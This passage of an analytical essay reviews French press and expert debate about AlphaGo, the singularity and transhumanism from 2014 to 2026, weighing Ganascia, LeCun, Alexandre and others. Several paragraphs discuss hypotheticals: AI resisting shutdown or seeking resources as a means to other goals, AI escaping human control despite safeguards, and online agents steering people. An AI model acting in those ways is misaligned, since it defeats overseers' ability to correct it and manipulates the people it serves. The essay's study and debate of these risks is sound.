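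The article also ran on Binaire, a blog hosted on Le Monde's website. Readers of the site could therefore find a detailed and cheerful explanation, but specialist researchers from outside the newsroom wrote it, not Le Monde's journalists.

Crediting the engineers is fair, and it corrects the picture of a machine that rose up and beat humanity by itself. The news site Atlantico had encouraged that picture on 12 March by putting the word "Skynet", the murderous computer system in the Terminator films, above *L'intelligence artificielle de Google remporte son match historique contre le grand maître* (2016). But who deserves the credit does not determine whether the technology is dangerous, since people also built the atomic bomb. Abiteboul and Cazenave discussed neither danger nor the singularity.

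### From a board game to the fate of humanity

Gènéthique's summary is right that AlphaGo could not set its own goals. Its engineers gave it the goal of winning, and it pursued that goal so literally that it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. It doesn't follow that the danger is science fiction, because Yudkowsky worried about goals that people supply. AlphaGo was harmless because it could only name the next move in a board game, which is no longer true once someone uses the same methods to run something important. Abiteboul and Cazenave called the methods very general and suggested applying them to logistics and genetics.

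The review also treated AlphaGo's reliance on existing techniques as a sign that little had changed. Stuart Russell, who had signed both of the 2015 letters, agreed in comments to the Future of Life Institute that nothing in the design was radically new, but he drew the opposite lesson. He told AFP that existing methods had turned out "even more powerful than we first thought", which made the question of the long-term outcome more urgent (quoted in Le Roux, *Rise of the Machines*, 2016). Russell's argument is the stronger one. If combining familiar parts in a new way can bring a result forward by ten years, another surprise could come without a new idea. The forecasts of human-level AI that Stuart Armstrong had collected all gave dates that were too early, while the forecast for go was too late, so experts could evidently be wrong in both directions.

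Ganascia, who had called Hawking's warning "over the top", told AFP that he saw no reason to speak of fears and that the result raised hopes for health and space exploration. Before the match he had said that common sense and humour might never be reproducible. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, said the win was "not the beginning of the end of humanity", provided that people aimed for safe AI and not merely capable AI.

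Others linked the match to a machine takeover. AFP's preview began with the doubling of computer power about every two years, went on to machines smarter than humans within decades, and presented the match as a test of AI's progress. The computer scientist Dong Xu said in the University of Sydney's *Defenceless against artificial intelligence* (2016) that a supercomputer "can always improve", because it would analyse a lost game and do better next time.

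AlphaGo improved by playing itself, which resembles the first rounds of the singularity argument, but it got better only at go, not at designing machines. People had chosen its networks, training method and goal, and more self-play would have changed none of them. Go is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning. As Dean points out, it has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. A computer can therefore play millions of games and determine the winner of each with certainty. In 2016 nobody had such a quick and reliable test for a better AI design.

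The Conversation's *Computer's Go victory reminds us that we need to question our reliance* (2016), a commentary published on 17 March, avoided both extremes. It expected many online agents that would observe people, infer their aims and use the information to steer them, a prospect it called "not quite an existential threat". It did not expect robots to chase people down the street. Its concern is much closer to what Crépel and Cardon call criticism than to prophecy, and did not depend on whether AlphaGo's methods would lead to general intelligence.

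*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes how DeepMind built on those methods. AlphaGo Zero learned go without any human games, and AlphaZero mastered chess within hours. AlphaProof, which combined AlphaZero's methods with language models, helped reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a version of Google's general model Gemini reached gold in 2025 with an approach inspired by AlphaGo. Hassabis has an obvious interest in linking his company's most famous match to its current products, but the claim that the win would change little in the discipline still looks wrong.

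One item on the list bears directly on the singularity. AlphaEvolve, a program that searches for better algorithms as AlphaGo searched for better moves, found a new way to multiply matrices, the operation on which nearly all modern neural networks depend. This is a small instance of AI improving the means of building AI, which AlphaGo could not do. People designed AlphaEvolve, a separate system, for this purpose years after the match in Seoul.

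## French arguments for and against the singularity

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, the Paris computer scientist who had called Hawking's warning "over the top", later wrote a book against the idea of the singularity, *Le mythe de la Singularité* (Ganascia, 2017). It came out just after the debate of 2014 to 2016. When Ganascia spoke at a public hearing in the French parliament on 19 January 2017, the deputy chairing the session said the book was due in February. The minutes are in *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), a parliamentary report on AI.

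By then Ganascia had published many books on AI, but he had made his objections to the singularity in shorter forms, including comments to AFP and a joint interview with Milad Doueihi, a historian of religions, which the online review La Vie des idées published in June 2014 as *De l'intelligence artificielle aux humanités numériques* (Gras, 2014). The ethics committee of the CNRS, the national research organisation, lists an interview he gave Le Monde in October 2020 (*Interview with Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*), but none of the press studies or press reviews discussed so far places him in the paper between 2014 and 2016.

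### From faster chips to superior machines

Kurzweil's forecasts depend on exponential growth. Olivier Ezratty, the consultant behind the Opinions Libres blog, explains the reasoning in *La dérive des exponentielles 1/3*. Growth is too small to notice at first, but it compounds until it transforms every industry. The reasoning is modelled on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Twenty years of doubling multiplies the number by about a thousand, and forty years by about a million.

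In the 2014 interview, Ganascia objected that Kurzweil claimed to be repeating John von Neumann's argument but had misused it. According to Ganascia, von Neumann had said that technology may grow exponentially without being able to surpass humans. Ganascia gave no reference for this.

Exponential growth eventually passes any fixed level, so if human ability were a point on the same scale as computing power, machines would have to pass it. Ganascia's objection therefore holds only if more computing power does not automatically bring more ability, which is quite possible. For example, if a program gained one unit of skill each time its computing power doubled, a thousandfold increase in power would add only about ten units.

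Steady doubling does not produce a singularity. A quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date, and no year differs in kind from the one before. A singularity would require each doubling to take less time than the last.

Better software can also make machines more capable, but its progress was much harder to extrapolate. Ezratty (2016) pointed out that nobody measured a Moore's law for algorithms, although much of the progress in computing came from them. Moore's law is also an odd basis for prediction because the chip industry plans by it, and companies working to meet a target may sustain a trend for decades without it being a law of nature. The philosopher Sacha Loeve (2020) discusses Moore's law as part of an "economy of promises" in which industries use roadmaps to anticipate the future.

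At the hearing, Ganascia described the history of AI as "braided time", in which forgotten techniques become important again. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that three layers of simple artificial neurons could carry out any logical function, but nobody knew how to make such a network learn its connections. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1959 could learn, but only with two layers. In 1986, researchers found a way to train deeper networks, and from 2010 networks with thirteen layers gave results that Ganascia called staggering.

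This stop-and-start history is a good argument against drawing a smooth curve through AI's past. But it also gives Kurzweil some support, because faster hardware helped turn an old idea into a breakthrough. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop these networks, wrote in 2016 that most researchers had neglected them from 1997 to 2012. They returned partly because graphics chips capable of over a trillion operations a second had come on sale for less than €1,000.

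Jean-Christophe Baillie, a robotics entrepreneur, told the same hearing that human-like AI would require a real theory of intelligence, which might take ten years or a hundred. He compared giving a date to claiming that someone in the 19th century could have predicted the theory of relativity. The comparison is a reason to doubt confident forecasts in either direction. But Baillie also assumes that a theory must come first, and engineers have often built things that worked before anyone could explain them.

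### Drives and goals

A machine more capable than people might still have no reason to act against them. Ganascia addressed this point by objecting to the phrase "an artificial intelligence." He told the parliamentarians that AI is a scientific discipline, so it is wrong to speak of it as a being. In 2014, he had said that the field's founders wanted to study intelligence by reproducing its different aspects separately, and that the public soon mistook this for an attempt to reproduce intelligence as a whole.

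The correction is useful because the phrase "an AI" makes it easy to imagine a character with wishes. But the founders' intentions in 1956 do not limit what their successors can build, and correcting the grammar used to describe a program does not make it safe.

LeCun made a fuller argument in the text he wrote for his visiting chair at the Collège de France, a public institution in Paris, where he gave his inaugural lecture on 4 February 2016. The text accompanies *Le « Deep learning », une révolution en Intelligence artificielle* (Collège de France, 2016). He wrote that evolution gave humans an instinct for self-preservation, a desire for resources and a tendency to turn violent under threat, but that intelligent machines would have no reason to share these drives unless their designers deliberately built them in. He called a scenario like the Terminator films "immensely improbable".

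This argument is close to Allan Tucker's reply to Hawking and has the same weakness. A machine may seek resources or resist being switched off just because that helps it reach another goal. LeCun himself wrote that future machines would have pleasures, fears and moral values, partly programmed and partly learned. If machines learn some of their values, their designers do not choose all of them.

He acknowledged that people would one day have to work out how to align machines' values with human morals, but only "in a few decades", when truly intelligent machines might be possible. Until then, he wrote, machines would not be able to set their own goals, and a car's computer would just drive the car. He had also signed the January 2015 letter calling for research on the problem straight away.

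Others at the parliamentary hearings were less sure that control could wait. Gérard Sabah, a retired CNRS research director, said that nobody had proved human-like AI either possible or impossible. He thought that AI, unlike other technologies, could learn and modify itself, which made its behaviour hard to guarantee. Henri Verdier, who ran the French state's digital services, told the rapporteurs in November 2016 that regulation and a few safeguards would not be enough to stop an AI from escaping human control. Neither man was a transhumanist or a Californian entrepreneur. Their doubts weaken the hopeful position of Joël de Rosnay (2015), a science adviser who wrote in the weekly L'Obs that increasingly intelligent networks would open new dimensions of the human brain, as long as people kept worldwide control of AI, which Verdier doubted they could do.

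### The missing common sense

LeCun's other argument was about how machines learn. He wrote that machines were still less intelligent than a rat. A €30 gadget could beat people at chess but do nothing else, because it lacked common sense. A person who reads that Jean picks up his phone and leaves the room knows that the phone has left too, and that Jean did not walk through the wall.

LeCun thought that people and animals learn mostly by watching the world, without anyone labelling it for them. He compared intelligence to a chocolate cake in which this unsupervised learning is the cake itself, supervised learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning, in which the machine only finds out whether its answer was right, is the cherry. AlphaGo's self-play is an example of reinforcement learning. Training machines to predict what comes next in a video might be one way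 to achieve unsupervised learning, but because the future is uncertain, the machines produced a blurry mixture of all the possibilities. LeCun said nobody knew whether solving this would take years or decades.

He also expected progress to be gradual and open, since no organisation could solve such a problem alone. This contradicts the idea of a singularity, which requires a sudden break. But gradual progress can still be fast, and people can lose control through many small improvements as surely as through one large one.

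Claude Berrou, an electronics researcher and member of the French Academy of Sciences, was more willing to use the word "singularity". He wrote in the Fondation Télécom report of 2016 that once scientists fully understood how the cortex is organised, and chips could handle enough connections, nothing would prevent them from building artificial cortices larger than human ones. He noted that some people called this the singularity. His version does not involve runaway self-improvement, and he did not say when scientists would fully understand the cortex.

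Danièle Tritsch and Jean Mariani, who published a book against transhumanism in 2018, thought that biology was the main obstacle. In *Transhumanisme*, an opinion piece on the website CNRS Le Journal, they argued that nobody can copy a mind onto a machine without knowing how a brain becomes a particular person's brain. This is a strong reply to Kurzweil's hopes of immortality and a fair one to Berrou, but it does not apply to machines that become intelligent in some other way. LeCun said that artificial neural networks are inspired by the brain in roughly the way that aeroplanes are inspired by birds.

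### Myth and money

French critics often describe the singularity in religious terms. Ganascia calls it a myth in his title, and Tritsch and Mariani call Kurzweil its "pope". In *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (February 2026), the Montreal researchers Leroux and Larivée write of its "messiahs" and compare its claims to pseudoscience. Kurzweil's predictions clearly resemble religious ones, since he gives a date for the singularity and promises eternal life after it.

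In the 2014 interview, Ganascia said that AI had developed as both a scientific project and a fiction. He noted that one of its founders, Marvin Minsky, loved science fiction and that another, John McCarthy, had written a short story. Doueihi went further and called intelligence one of the founding myths of computing. If they are right, the researchers who dismiss the singularity work in a field that, like the singularity, grew out of both science and fiction.

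The singularity's resemblance to religious belief may explain why people find the idea attractive, but it does not show that the idea is false. The comparison also fits some versions of the idea much better than others. Hawking did not promise salvation, and his argument about machines that redesign themselves does not depend on Kurzweil's claims about immortality.

Ganascia's book also compares those who raise the alarm to firefighters who start fires. The comparison fits DeepMind's founders, who signed the January 2015 letter while building some of the most advanced AI in the world. Tritsch and Mariani similarly accuse transhumanists of attracting investment by promising an end to disease and death. These criticisms are reasons to check what such people say, but they don't refute it, since someone who builds a dangerous machine may know more about its dangers than anyone else. People who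 offer reassurance, such as LeCun, who worked for Facebook, may also have a financial interest in doing so.

### Laurent Alexandre and the column

Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon who founded the health website Doctissimo and ran a gene-sequencing company, was prominent on the other side of the debate. He gave his views to the parliamentary rapporteurs on 9 November 2016 and spoke again at the public hearing in January.

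In November, he said that AI and people would complement each other only for a time. Once deep learning was powerful enough to produce strong, self-aware machines, they could replace humans. He also predicted that AI would code better and faster than average programmers within fifteen years, and that mediocre human coding would not survive beyond 2025, about six years earlier. He did not mention machines that redesign themselves, so he was forecasting replacement rather than a singularity in the strict sense.

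Most of his testimony was about economic power. He argued that American and Chinese companies had the data needed to train AI, while France had good programmers but not the data, which made it a "digital colony". In January, he said that humanity was not about to face HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and that sovereignty, schools and training were more urgent than fantasies about strong AI. He cited LeCun as ruling out a Terminator scenario before 2035. LeCun's Collège de France text contains no such date and describes the scenario as immensely improbable, not as some way off.

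Ganascia disagreed about superior machines but ended his own talk at that hearing with the same, more immediate worry about who owned the existing ones. He said that private companies were moving into defence, security, finance and justice, and that the state lacked the images to match their face recognition.

Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée, who chaired the government's advisory council on employment, objected to Alexandre's certainty. She said supermarkets had been able to automate their tills for years and still had not finished. Costs and social choices affect how fast a technology spreads, and a promise of great progress within two years makes it easier to raise money. Alexandre replied that he had called the future unpredictable and had no certainties. Minutes earlier, he had said that by 2050 everyone whose skills did not complement AI would be unemployed or in a subsidised job.

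Alexandre also wrote a regular column in Le Monde. The main account of it comes from opponents, Pièces et main d'œuvre, a radical Grenoble group that campaigns against new technologies. *Transhumanisme*, dated May 2015, complained that Le Monde was giving transhumanism a weekly column under Alexandre's name and that nobody protested. *Intelligence artificielle & technofascisme* (2023) added that the column had run for several years, until 2018, and had made him famous. The first text is good evidence that the column existed by the spring of 2015, because the group was describing a newspaper that anyone could buy. The end date is less certain, because it depends on the group's memory five years later.

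The charge that the column promoted transhumanism is harder to assess, because neither text quotes the column. Pièces et main d'œuvre cites a 2012 talk as evidence of Alexandre's belief in extreme longevity. In it, he told his audience that some of them would live for a thousand years. In January 2017, however, he told parliament that transhumanist ideology had encouraged people to play God, and asked for international regulation. He may have been more cautious in front of parliamentarians than in print, or his emphasis may have changed. Pièces et main d'œuvre also calls transhumanism a form of scientific Nazism, so it is not a neutral source on what he meant.

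### The transhumanists nobody mentioned

Gabriel Dorthe spent years among members of the French Transhumanist Association for his doctoral thesis, *Malédiction des objets absents* (Dorthe, 2019). He found the public debate on transhumanism highly polarised and virulent. He also found that its participants rarely described transhumanism as a movement of activists with their own associations, and instead attributed it vaguely to distant powers, especially Silicon Valley and South-East Asia.

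Alexandre's testimony fits this closely. He spoke of transhumanist urges in the world's "various Silicon Valleys" and of an Asia-Pacific region that thought it could do anything. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) still describes transhumanism as Silicon Valley's main ideology and Kurzweil as its founder, although Dorthe traces transhumanism through several earlier figures and groups. Pièces et main d'œuvre is an exception, because in 2015 it named the French association and complained that a Paris engineering school had hosted the association's conference the previous November.

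Dorthe describes the people he met as an audience for the promises of science and technology, not as engineers who mistook their dreams for reality. In his account, they were hesitant activists who wanted others to take them seriously and who split whenever they tried to enter party politics. They do not resemble the powerful ideologues whom the critics attack. But Dorthe studied the organised movement, and Google's investments could matter far more to the future of AI than a small French association. His thesis also does not count newspaper articles, so it cannot show how often Le Monde made the omission he describes.

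### The forecasts in 2026

Ezratty's complaint that nobody measured progress in software is out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. In 2025, METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months over six years, on tasks that mostly involved software. Kurzweil's critics were right that faster chips alone do not guarantee such growth, but the abilities METR measures have grown exponentially.

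AlphaEvolve's new way to multiply matrices is more directly relevant to the singularity. It is a small example of the feedback the argument requires, in which AI improves the computation that AI relies on. Ganascia's objection to extrapolating from computing power does not address it. But people still direct the work, and one improvement does not show that each later one will come sooner.

Alexandre's forecast about mediocre coding has held up well. AI models now write much of the routine code that programmers used to write. But he had tied the replacement of humans to self-aware machines, and the models became able to do this work without anyone having to settle whether they are conscious.

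LeCun was right that learning by prediction would matter. Today's language models learn largely by predicting the next piece of a text, which is close to what he hoped to do with video. His timetable looks too slow, because machines now carry out long tasks on their own and aligning their goals is already a problem. He also expected progress to be open, but leading developers now withhold many details of how they build their best models.

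The critics' arguments have changed less than the technology has. Leroux and Larivée drew heavily on Ganascia's 2017 book, and none of the works they cite is later than 2024. The CNRS committee lists Ganascia's October 2020 interview with Le Monde under a title that calls for "a strong reflection on the limits to be imposed" on future AI, which is close to what the signatories of the January 2015 letter wanted.
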